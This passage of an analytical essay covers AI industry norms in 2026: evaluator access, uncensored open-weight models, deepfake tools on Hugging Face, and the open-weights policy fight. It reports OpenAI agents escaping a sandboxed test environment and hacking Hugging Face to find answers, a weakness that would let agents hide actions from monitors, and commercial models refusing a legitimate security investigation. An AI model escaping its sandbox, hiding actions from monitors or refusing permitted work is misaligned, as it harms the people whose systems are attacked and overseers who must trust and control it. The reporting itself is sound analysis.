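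The employees had addressed their request to the US government. By November the White House had set up a line to China for reporting AI incidents and persuaded leading companies to sign a voluntary accord on safety controls. Neither measure is designed to slow AI development, and it is unclear whether the letter contributed to either.

### How far the doors opened

In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, laptops, office space and internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic can demand redactions in a few categories, including customer data and model architecture, but Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) notes that METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators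 get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

METR had such access to Anthropic in an earlier project, separate from the September pledge. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR also judged that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. In the published version of METR's findings, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, arguing that it was commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

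Amodei had thus asked the industry to slow down while his own company was speeding up. He had promised only to admit evaluators and had said that limits on speed would need coordination, so he didn't strictly contradict himself. But the speedup is evidence that his essay had only a modest effect. In November he proposed that the law require embedded evaluators and set speed limits on AI that improves itself.

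OpenAI moved towards its pledge more slowly. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company published seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication, much as in coordinated vulnerability disclosure. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. The four would see some unreleased models, training data and source code, depending on the task. METR, for example, would study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

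Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety group called Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the industry has no standards for such assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He also notes that OpenAI cited the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge.

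The September promise still did some good because it gave critics a standard, "employee-like access", by which to judge the programme. Even partial access can be valuable. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, found a weakness that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors.

### What staff can threaten

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and a researcher who resigns can take that knowledge to a competitor. This gives employees influence, but they won't necessarily use it for restraint. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The employees had restored a chief executive whom the board did not trust, and many of them also stood to profit from a share sale that his dismissal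 had put in doubt.

An employer learns much more from a credible threat to leave than from a signature. Most signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* risked very little, since their own managers had signed it and two of the largest employers welcomed it on the first day. The letter is good evidence of what people inside the companies believed, but weak evidence that they would quit if nothing changed. In the Maven protest, about one person resigned for every 300 who signed.

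Amodei describes a quieter form of pressure. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. Recruiters plausibly pay attention to the candidates they lose, but Amodei is describing the appeal of the company he runs. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may name the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give competitors a false idea of how much it matters.

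Employees who press for outside scrutiny can also lose their jobs. At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They had pushed for more safety collaboration across the industry and raised concerns about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account, says the company suspected them of leaking details of its models' design to an outside safety researcher. Security staff had found that some of them used disappearing messages to talk to that researcher.

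OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement carried in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The researchers replied that they had followed the working norms of the time and had kept senior executives and board members informed. Outsiders cannot settle this dispute. But Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three worried their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The firings could have that effect whichever side is right, because a researcher who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs may decide that talking to an outside evaluator isn't worth the risk.

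### Developers with no employer to petition

All these methods depend on an organization that wants to keep its employees and protect its reputation. Project Maven's critics could write to Pichai. A hobbyist who modifies models alone has no staff to protest and no office where METR's evaluators could work.

Most of the letters made no requests of scattered developers. The 2023 letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. Emad Mostaque, who ran the open-weight company Stability AI, signed it and published new language models a few weeks later. This was consistent with the letter because the models were far weaker than GPT-4. Open Assistant, a volunteer project that Yannic Kilcher helped to lead, also released its models that April. LAION, the German non-profit behind the project, had responded to the call for a pause by petitioning for a publicly funded supercomputer for open research.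 *Pacing the Frontier* likewise concerned the automation of frontier research, which almost no one on a model hub has the resources to attempt.

Some signatories did work for companies that publish weights. Schulman's employer had published Inkling, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* lists signatories from Mistral, a French open-weight developer. But companies with an interest in open weights had published a letter defending them that same month, and no open-weight developer is known to have withheld a model because of *Pacing the Frontier*. The same is true of the earlier appeals and of the statement against GPT-4chan, which the model's maker dismissed. Some developers may have quietly given up a project, but no case has been documented in eight years of letters and pledges.

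The difficulty grows with the number of developers. In the example of the two companies, each would slow down if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to do so. Suppose instead that there are five companies, that each is 90% likely to keep its word, and that one company racing ahead would ruin the agreement. For any one company, the chance that the other four all keep their word is about 66%, so it should still slow down. With 50 developers, the chance that the other 49 all keep their word is below 1%, and even a frightened developer has no reason to slow down.

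Amodei's own plan uses other means against developers who would not join. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips, prevent the theft of models and stop unauthorized distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. These measures are forms of denial, so they would work even on a developer who had never heard of the letter.

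Connor Leahy's decision not to release his copy of GPT-2 is still the closest example of peers talking an independent developer out of a release, and they did it through conversation rather than a petition.

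## Uncensored models on Hugging Face: defiance as a source of status

Leahy cancelled his release partly to signal good faith to other researchers. Many developers on Hugging Face signal the opposite by putting words such as "uncensored", "unrestricted" and "unleashed" in the names of their models. An uncensored model is a copy of an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. If a developer gains admirers by defying the people who object, a campaign to delegitimize these models could lead to more of them.

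### Ten times as many models

Removing the refusals from an open-weight model is now cheap and takes little skill. In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular technique, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that more than 6,500 models had one of three common tags for uncensored models in July, and that many were still on the site in November. The July count covers a wider category, so the difference between the two counts doesn't measure how many models people added after May.

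Even 6,500 models would be only about 0.2% of the more than 3 million on the site, based on the total in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). The counts also measure uploads, not people, and one developer may upload a dozen versions of the same model.

The growth is weak evidence of defiance, because the work became easier over the same period. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that altering a model used to require a senior employee at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. When something gets that much easier, more people do it, including many who don't care what others think of them.

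### How condemnation can earn esteem

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that when people believe they are free to do something and then feel that freedom threatened, they want to restore it, a response he called reactance. The urge grows with the importance of the freedom and the severity of the threat. They may do the forbidden thing, come to like it more, or turn against whoever forbade it. AI developers who have always published freely should therefore resent a prohibition more than nuclear engineers, who never expected to publish freely.

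The wording of a demand affects whether people comply. In the 1970s James Pennebaker and Deborah Sanders put up signs in university toilets telling people not to write on the walls, and a stern order from an authority attracted more graffiti than a polite request. In a small French experiment published in 2000, strangers asked passers-by for bus money. One in ten gave some, but nearly half did when the stranger added that they were free to refuse. Christopher Carpenter's 2013 review of 42 such studies, with about 22,000 participants, found that adding this phrase worked in most settings, but less well when people did not have to act at once. It may therefore work less well on developers, who seldom decide on the spot to publish a model.

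Stephen Rains pooled another 20 studies, with 4,942 participants, and concluded that reactance is a mixture of anger and negative thoughts about the message. Most such studies ask people to read something and report how they feel, so they are better evidence that a bossy message fails to persuade than that it drives people to do what it forbids.

Status requires a group, whereas reactance can affect someone who is alone. In *Delinquent Boys* (1955), the sociologist Albert Cohen argued that working-class boys who did badly by their schools' standards formed gangs that reversed those standards, so that the boys earned respect for conduct their teachers condemned. Sarah Thornton's *Club Cultures* (1995) describes something similar among British clubbers, for whom tabloid outrage made a music scene seem authentic, while tabloid approval could ruin it.

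Gresham Sykes and David Matza disputed Cohen's account in 1957. They thought most delinquents accepted ordinary morality and made excuses for breaking it, for instance by attacking the people who condemned them. If so, critics can still appeal to that morality, whereas if Cohen was right, outside criticism only raises the offender's standing.

The simple rule from the first section helps separate these possibilities. Suppose an uncensored model is worth 2 to its developer. Outsiders condemn it strongly (a = −10), but the developer gives their views a weight of only 0.1, so the total falls to 1. Now suppose the condemnation also provokes spite or applause worth 2, which raises the total to 3. The developer publishes in both cases and appears to ignore the criticism, but the criticism made publishing less appealing in the first case and more appealing in the second. To show that condemnation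 backfires, we would need to know what the developer would have done without it.

### What the makers say

In *Uncensored Models* (2023), Eric Hartford gave four reasons for making such models. He thinks the usual refusals reflect American popular culture and a progressive political bias, and that every group deserves a model that suits it. He also argues that refusals interfere with legal uses, such as writing a novel with a murderer in it, and that the owner of a computer should decide what it does. Finally, he says that anyone who wants to build different values into a model needs to start from one without built-in refusals. He grants that refusals are good in a public chatbot and that spreading instructions for bombs is not a worthy goal.

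Hartford could have held all these views without any critics. But he also wrote that people who oppose all uncensored models are not very interesting or complex, and he recommended the models for, among other things, "sexy stories and the lulz" (internet slang for laughs, often at someone's expense). Later, in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, he asked OpenAI's model to argue against him because he expected it to be more civil than the "shrill demagoguery" of his human opponents. He evidently enjoyed the argument, but that doesn't mean he made the models in order to have it.

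An attack on Hartford may have won him support. *LLM Finetuning*, a web page of links, reproduces a yearly list of posts from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run AI models on their own computers. The first post is a call to support Hartford, the maker of WizardLM-7B-Uncensored. It alleges that another user was threatening him and trying to get him fired from Microsoft and have the model taken down. A copied list is poor evidence of how popular the post was. Even if thousands of people backed him, they may have wanted to protect him from harassment rather than reward him for defying anyone. *You're doing gods work son* (Delcos, 2023), a compliment posted on the model's own page, calls him "maybe the best" and mentions no critics.

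Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool that automatically removes refusals from models, gives more political reasons. He told NPR that very few companies decide what is acceptable, which creates a "stifling intellectual climate", and that leaving unrestricted models only to the powerful would lock in their power forever. He is already working to keep his tool available in case Hugging Face and similar sites ban the models it produces. This looks more like reactance than anything in Hartford's essay, since the prospect of a ban has made him work harder. But someone who fears concentrated power would make the same preparations without any spite.

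### What the users say

Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied r/LocalLLaMA more systematically. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments written between March 2023 and January 2025 and used software to sort them by topic. They then selected the posts with the most comments within the relevant topics, and one researcher read this sample for recurring themes. The paper gives the sample as 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one place and as 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another. Selecting the most-discussed posts probably favours subjects that people argue about.

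Forum members gave many practical reasons for using open models. Some wanted to keep their code or personal data away from large companies, and one needed to protect the privacy of therapy patients. Others complained that hosted models changed without warning and broke their work. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost $20 in electricity at home and $400 through the cheapest online service.

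These reasons explain why someone would run a model at home, but not why they would want one without refusals, since an ordinary open-weight model is just as private and cheap. When explaining why they wanted uncensored models, members mainly complained about "paternalistic" safety filters. One compared a filtered model to "a dull knife that can't cut". They used uncensored models for horror stories and erotic role-play, and wanted to set their own safety standards.

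Some of this may well be reactance against the software rather than against moral critics. Hartford's remark that he does not want his model "arguing with me" expresses irritation that software on his own computer refuses his requests. A public campaign against uncensored models did not cause that irritation, and ending the campaign would not relieve it, though a model that refused fewer harmless requests might.

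Hugging Face itself has suffered from needless refusals. When it tried to analyse the July 2026 attack on its systems, the safety guardrails of commercial models blocked its requests, so it turned to an open-weight model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Security testers have a similar problem because they need to imitate attackers. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that sells them access to altered models but had not yet introduced robust checks on its customers. A firm with paying customers has a good reason to offer such models even if others condemn it.

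Most of the esteem that Lee and colleagues observed went to people who had made something useful. Members thanked one developer for an app that runs models on a phone, and others for a dataset and a collection of test results. When the maker of one fine-tuned model could not afford to train larger versions, other members donated the computing power. This esteem resembles the credit that security researchers get for finding a flaw, and it does not depend on outsiders disapproving of the work.

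Some members were also defiant toward governments and welcomed the release of weights because it made legislation harder to enforce. Many regarded "safety" as a cover for large companies that wanted to shut out competitors. They also argued, correctly, that bad actors will exist whether or not open models do, but this doesn't address the worry that better tools can let bad actors do more harm.

On this evidence, usefulness and a wish for control explain most of the demand, and defiance is an additional motive for a minority. But the study examined why people adopt open models and did not measure how much esteem developers gained from being condemned. It also ended before removing refusals became as easy as it is now, and before open-weight models were much help to hackers.

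### Telling defiance from usefulness

An experiment would separate these motives better than interviews. Hugging Face could attach a stern warning to some uncensored models, chosen at random, and a neutral description to others. If the warning increased downloads, that would be reactance among users. To study makers, researchers could compare the number of new uploads in the weeks after a widely reported condemnation with the number in the weeks after a popular new base model appears. They could also check whether condemned models get more likes than equally capable models released equally early, since late models get fewer likes anyway.

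Another test is whether downloads of uncensored copies fall when a developer's next official model refuses fewer harmless requests. They should fall if people want the copies mainly because the originals refuse such requests, but people who enjoy defiance would have no reason to stop downloading them.

Thornton's study of clubbers suggests looking at how these developers respond to establishment approval. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* reports that one of Silicon Valley's best-known investment firms funded uncensored AI, and it quotes Hartford's essay at length. If these developers drew their standing from being outcasts, the money should have embarrassed them, and there is little sign that it did. The test is imperfect because the firm is a prominent opponent of AI regulation and may not count as part of the establishment they oppose.

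People copy withdrawn models for many reasons, so putting one back online does not by itself show defiance. In 2024 Microsoft researchers published the model WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it and put it back online. Nobody had accused these people of anything, and they may just have wanted a good free model that was about to disappear.

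### A rule against models "designed" for attack

Hugging Face can block a model whatever the developer's motives, as it did with GPT-4chan. Its policy, as given in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, forbids content designed to damage computer systems or gain unauthorized access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. The company may also moderate material outside these categories case by case, but ConductAtlas points out that the policy does not define the criteria for doing so.

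The word "designed" makes the rule hard to apply to uncensored models. A model that answers every question will also answer a hacker's questions, but its maker may have intended it for novelists. Many altered copies of GLM-5.3 followed that model's release, and in early October 2026 Hugging Face took down one that its maker had explicitly marketed for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that the same maker still offered another altered GLM-5.3 on the site and advertised an "unrestricted" version of a different model. Users had to accept conditions before downloading the altered GLM-5.3. Other developers continued to promote models for offensive security, and one group claimed to have tested its model by having it write working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

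From the outside, the company seems to have removed the model because of how its developer described it. A developer can avoid removal by describing the next model less candidly, which would not protect anyone from an attack. The removal might still make defiance less rewarding, because a developer who wants admiration for breaking a rule has to let people know he is breaking it, and a vague description makes that harder.

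Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, thinks it matters that Hugging Face hosts uncensored models, even though determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves. His point applies mainly to the opportunists in Commey's analysis, who have few other sources. But the easier it becomes to alter a model at home, the less a takedown delays them.

Members of r/LocalLLaMA argued that bans would push people towards riskier downloads. They have a point. Hugging Face works with a security company that scans models for malicious code, according to Australia's eSafety Commissioner (*Hugging Face*), while an anonymous file-sharing network offers no such check. But the people most at risk from an infected file would be those who went looking for a banned model.

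Specialists disagree about where to set the rule, so Hugging Face has no consensus to enforce. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make it possible to remove refusals, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn".

### Deepfake tools, where the stigma is strong

Few people will publicly defend making a nude picture of a real woman without her consent. Hugging Face's senior leaders called the practice "massively harmful" in a 2024 article for Teen Vogue, and the site's policy forbids sexual content made without explicit consent. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* says the company wants to protect people's consent to how others represent them. Violations of this rule have an identifiable victim, which violations of the rule against attack models usually lack. If stigma were enough to keep a kind of tool off the site, it should have kept off the tools for making these pictures.

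In June 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing "Spaces", which are pages where visitors can run a model without downloading it. It asked each to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven did. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* adds that only 3% of all the Spaces the group audited moderated their output at all.

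AI Forensics also put up a dummy image editor that recorded requests without producing pictures. It received 1,081 submissions in a week, although nothing marked it as an adult service. About 73% (roughly 790) were sexual. Of these, 83% were attempts to undress or sexualize the person in the picture, and 6.7% (about 53) involved someone who appeared to be a minor. The test shows that many people will make such requests when no one stops them, though one dummy page can't show what visitors to the whole site want.

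These results are not evidence of defiance. The seven Spaces were general image editors, and their developers may never have thought about people using them to undress someone in a photo. Paul Bouchaud, the group's lead researcher, says in IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes* that the platform applies no safeguards, so each developer decides whether to add some, and most do not.

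Other uploaders knowingly share tools for making fake nudes. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found one user with more than a dozen such tools targeting prominent people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and a senior judge. In 2025, Transformer and 404 Media had found hundreds of tools aimed at female celebrities, many with explicit file names, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Hugging Face removed some tools after these reports, but many similar ones remained, and most of the users identified in Transformer's earlier investigation apparently kept their accounts.

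The law gives Hugging Face less reason to act than one might expect. Sharing such images is illegal in the United States and Britain, but when Transformer published its findings, neither country had a ban in force on distributing the tools, though Britain had passed one.

### The norm or its enforcement?

The main weakness in restraining deepfake tools is enforcement. The rule is clear, the company's leaders believe in it, and journalists can find violations by reading file names. An example with invented numbers illustrates how stronger enforcement could achieve more than shaming uploaders. Suppose people upload 100 forbidden tools a month and Hugging Face removes 5% of those on the site each month. The number available settles at about 2,000. A campaign that shamed half the uploaders into stopping would reduce it to about 1,000. If the company instead removed 50% a month, the number would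 fall to about 200, even if no uploaders stopped.

The calculation ignores copies elsewhere, which are a serious problem. In May 2025, after pressure from payment processors, the model-sharing site Civitai announced that it would ban models of real people. Its users organized to save the models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they moved them to Hugging Face. Brehm would have predicted this sort of behaviour. When Miami banned phosphate detergents in the early 1970s, researchers found that people there rated them more highly than did people in Tampa, who could still buy them. But Civitai's users may also have simply wanted to keep the models. Whatever their motives, the ban achieved much less because another site accepted the files.

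Hugging Face would need a clearer rule before stricter enforcement against uncensored language models. Deleting everything tagged "uncensored" would remove tools that security researchers and novelists have good reasons to use, and developers would soon drop the tag. It would also give people like Weidmann the ban they have been preparing for. A narrower rule against models trained or promoted for attacks would be easier to defend, provided the company applied it to all of them.

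Hugging Face, which writes this rule, may soon have a new owner. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed in September 2026 to buy it for $12.93 billion. Lilly (2026), in *It's Official*, noted that the deal still had to pass regulatory review. He also recalled that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before and considers concentration of power the biggest risk in AI.

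Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would stay open to "every model builder" and support every kind of hardware. He was reassuring developers who feared that Nvidia would favour its own products, and the promise does not prevent the site from enforcing its content policy. But any large removal will now lead to accusations that Nvidia broke its word. Nvidia also benefits when people run more models, whatever the models do, because many will run on its chips. Huang said that Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, which would be useful to a site that has relied on reporters to find violations of its policy. The October removal came after the agreement, but nothing connects the two.

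Payment processors could force Civitai to change because it depended on them for its income. They would have much less power over a site owned by Nvidia, whose quarterly sales exceed $90 billion. But Nvidia has regulators, shareholders and corporate customers who may not want it associated with a tool for making fake nude images of members of Congress.

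## The 2026 dispute over open weights: do safety norms serve established firms?

In July 2026, AI companies began to argue in public about whether talk of "safety" helps large companies shut out competitors, a suspicion already common on r/LocalLLaMA. The suspicion matters even if it is wrong, because developers who hold it may ignore a warning about a release even when the evidence is strong.

### An attack that both sides could cite

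OpenAI was testing its agents on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Between 9 and 13 July, the agents got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites a Bloomberg report that this took the agents hours and would have taken a skilled person weeks.

Hugging Face then had to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), commercial models refused to help because the log was full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the credentials in the log were sent outside the company.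 Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) identified the models that had refused as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

Supporters of open weights could point out that the attack came from inside a closed laboratory and that an open model helped the victim. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026) quotes him and adds that his business is built on such models.

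Safety advocates were more worried about what would happen once open models were capable of a similar attack. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, put open models three to six months behind the closed models that carried out the attack.

The attack alone does not prove either side right. Hugging Face's difficulty was that a model refused to help, and a closed provider could also fix that by giving verified investigators a less restricted model. Hugging Face advised defenders to keep a capable model ready on their own machines, but wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

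### The letter of 24 July

The letter also closely followed Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that nearly matched the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that this release triggered the letter, and that the Trump administration had been considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories.

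Twenty-five companies and organizations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on the first day, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They compared open weights to the open-source software that now runs most of the internet, although nobody can patch downloaded copies of a model the way they can patch a program. They argued that open models increase competition, free customers from dependence on one supplier, and let small businesses and universities use advanced AI cheaply.

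The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and nobody can easily trace modified copies. But they opposed prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many outside researchers will find more flaws than one company's staff. They also argued that relying on a few closed providers would create single points of failure. They asked the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions". They defended distillation as a normal technique but accepted targeted legal action against unlawful copying.

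PPC Land counted 77 signatories by 27 July, and Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 by 3 August. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but joined over the weekend. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, thinks they reconsidered because attention had turned to their absence. If so, reputational pressure pushed two of the largest AI companies towards openness in a few days. But signing required little of them, since the letter does not oblige anyone to publish a model.

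### Amodei's answer

Anthropic did not sign. Dario Amodei explained why on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*, where he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban.

His main fear, according to the full post on Anthropic's website, is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression. That danger exists whether or not the government publishes the weights, and the worst model might be one it trains in secret. He also fears that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and thinks open weights may be riskier here because developers can hardly monitor or withdraw them. But he sees no point in stopping American businesses from using them, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to carry out such attacks. He acknowledges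 that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition and says this has never been his goal.

Amodei instead proposed measures against large-scale distillation and chip sales to China, which he later made part of his plan for pacing AI. He also wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

He agreed with the letter about access, competition and customer control, but disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He warned that a capable model might soon help someone turn a virus into a weapon with easily available materials, while defending against that virus would take years even in the best case. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions.

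Masnick was not persuaded, and the rest of his title accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". He has a point about the tests. If a model had to keep its safeguards after modification, almost no capable open-weight model could pass today, and the requirement would work much like a ban. But it is reasonable to fail a model because anyone can turn it to mass murder. Amodei also mentions research that might make open models safer, so the requirement need not exclude them forever.

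### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was the usual result of regulation.

In October 2023, Google Brain co-founder Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were creating fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. He said this fear had become "a weapon for lobbyists". He particularly disliked the proposal to license AI developers, which Sam Altman had recommended to the US Senate that May.

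The same month, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture and warned that a few companies would end up controlling AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its model, Claude, to attack about 30 organizations. LeCun told an alarmed senator that he was "being played" by people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence.

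In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said were harming start-ups. In July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE, he extended the charge to the leading closed laboratories, saying they wanted the government "to eliminate their open source competition".

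Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said on a podcast in January 2026 that no company should ask governments for more regulation, because executives who do so are speaking up for themselves. In July he shared the open letter in his first post on X (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*).

The replies from the accused vary greatly in strength. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with LeCun and that it was better to discuss the dangers before they arrived, which denies the charge but is not evidence against it. Altman wrote in 2023 that regulatory capture was bad and that rules should leave weaker models alone. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before each release would be disastrous, so OpenAI did not keep pressing for the licences that had alarmed Ng.

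Amodei's reply to Sacks was easier to check. He pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed warnings about extinction, told Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. That is a good defense of Hinton's own motives, but it doesn't settle whether the companies are acting out of self-interest.

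### Bootleggers and Baptists

In a 1983 article, the economist Bruce Yandle offered a way to discuss such motives without accusing anyone of lying. His example was American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained without having to conspire with the Baptists, because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day.

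Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied Yandle's idea to AI in 2023. He cast people who sincerely feared the technology as the Baptists, and executives who would profit from rules that kept competitors out as the bootleggers. Such rules might harm the AI start-ups his firm invests in. The letter has a similar alliance behind it, listing Mozilla and the volunteer-founded EleutherAI alongside companies that sell chips.

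Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that how a company makes money helps predict its view of open weights. The table applies this to the main parties.

| Company | Position on the letter | Main interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Signed on the first day | Open models need chips, and Nvidia sells most of them |
| Hugging Face | Signed on the first day | It hosts open models |
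| Meta | Signed on the first day | It earns from advertising, so free models mostly hurt its competitors |
| OpenAI and Google | Signed within days | They sell closed models but also publish some open ones |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | It sells closed models and has published no open ones |

NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* describes Meta's and Nvidia's interests and quotes Huang's remark that free AI "should be great for chips". Open models can hurt Anthropic and OpenAI even when customers stay. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that such models limit what closed companies can charge, whether or not many customers switch.

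Nvidia's interests are more mixed than the table suggests. Its purchase of Hugging Face should close in the first half of 2027. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. But Nvidia has invested in Anthropic and OpenAI, so it also profits if closed models succeed. Its clearest conflict with Amodei is over China, because he wants to stop sales of advanced chips there.

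Yandle's idea is most useful for examining a rule's details. In 1977 Congress in effect required new coal-fired power stations to fit scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler showed in 1981 that environmentalists and mining interests in the eastern states, whose dirtier coal would otherwise have lost customers, had both backed this rule. The pollution was real, but the rule was more expensive than it needed to be because the mining interests had helped to choose the remedy.

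Amodei's proposals look mixed by this standard. Action against distillation would directly protect Anthropic's products. Compulsory testing would also apply to Anthropic, though a rich company can afford it more easily than a poor one. Amodei opposed a ban on open models, the measure that would have protected Anthropic most bluntly.

Anthropic's own products offer a clearer example of mixed motives. When the company released Fable 5 in June 2026, it passed requests about risky subjects, including hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation, to a weaker model. It told users about the switch for every subject except distillation. According to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), researchers saw this as an attempt to hamper open-source AI. Anthropic apologized and made the switch visible within two days. Treating distillation, a commercial threat, like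 biological weapons was bound to make people suspicious of the whole list.

The events of that June also count against the idea that Anthropic issued its warnings only for commercial gain. On 12 June the White House learned of a way around Fable's safeguards and barred foreign nationals from using Fable and its parent model, Mythos. Anthropic withdrew both models because it could not easily comply. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports that critics accused the company of helping to cause the ban. It cites a Financial Times count in which five of every 1,000 words in Anthropic's public statements that year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. The count doesn't measure motive, but a company that only wanted to hurt its competitors would probably not have chosen a campaign that took its own best products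 off the market.

### Is the warning true?

A mixed motive does not make a warning false. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, supported international limits on them. It probably expected to profit from selling substitutes. But the ozone layer really was thinning, and the limits governments agreed the next year helped to save it.

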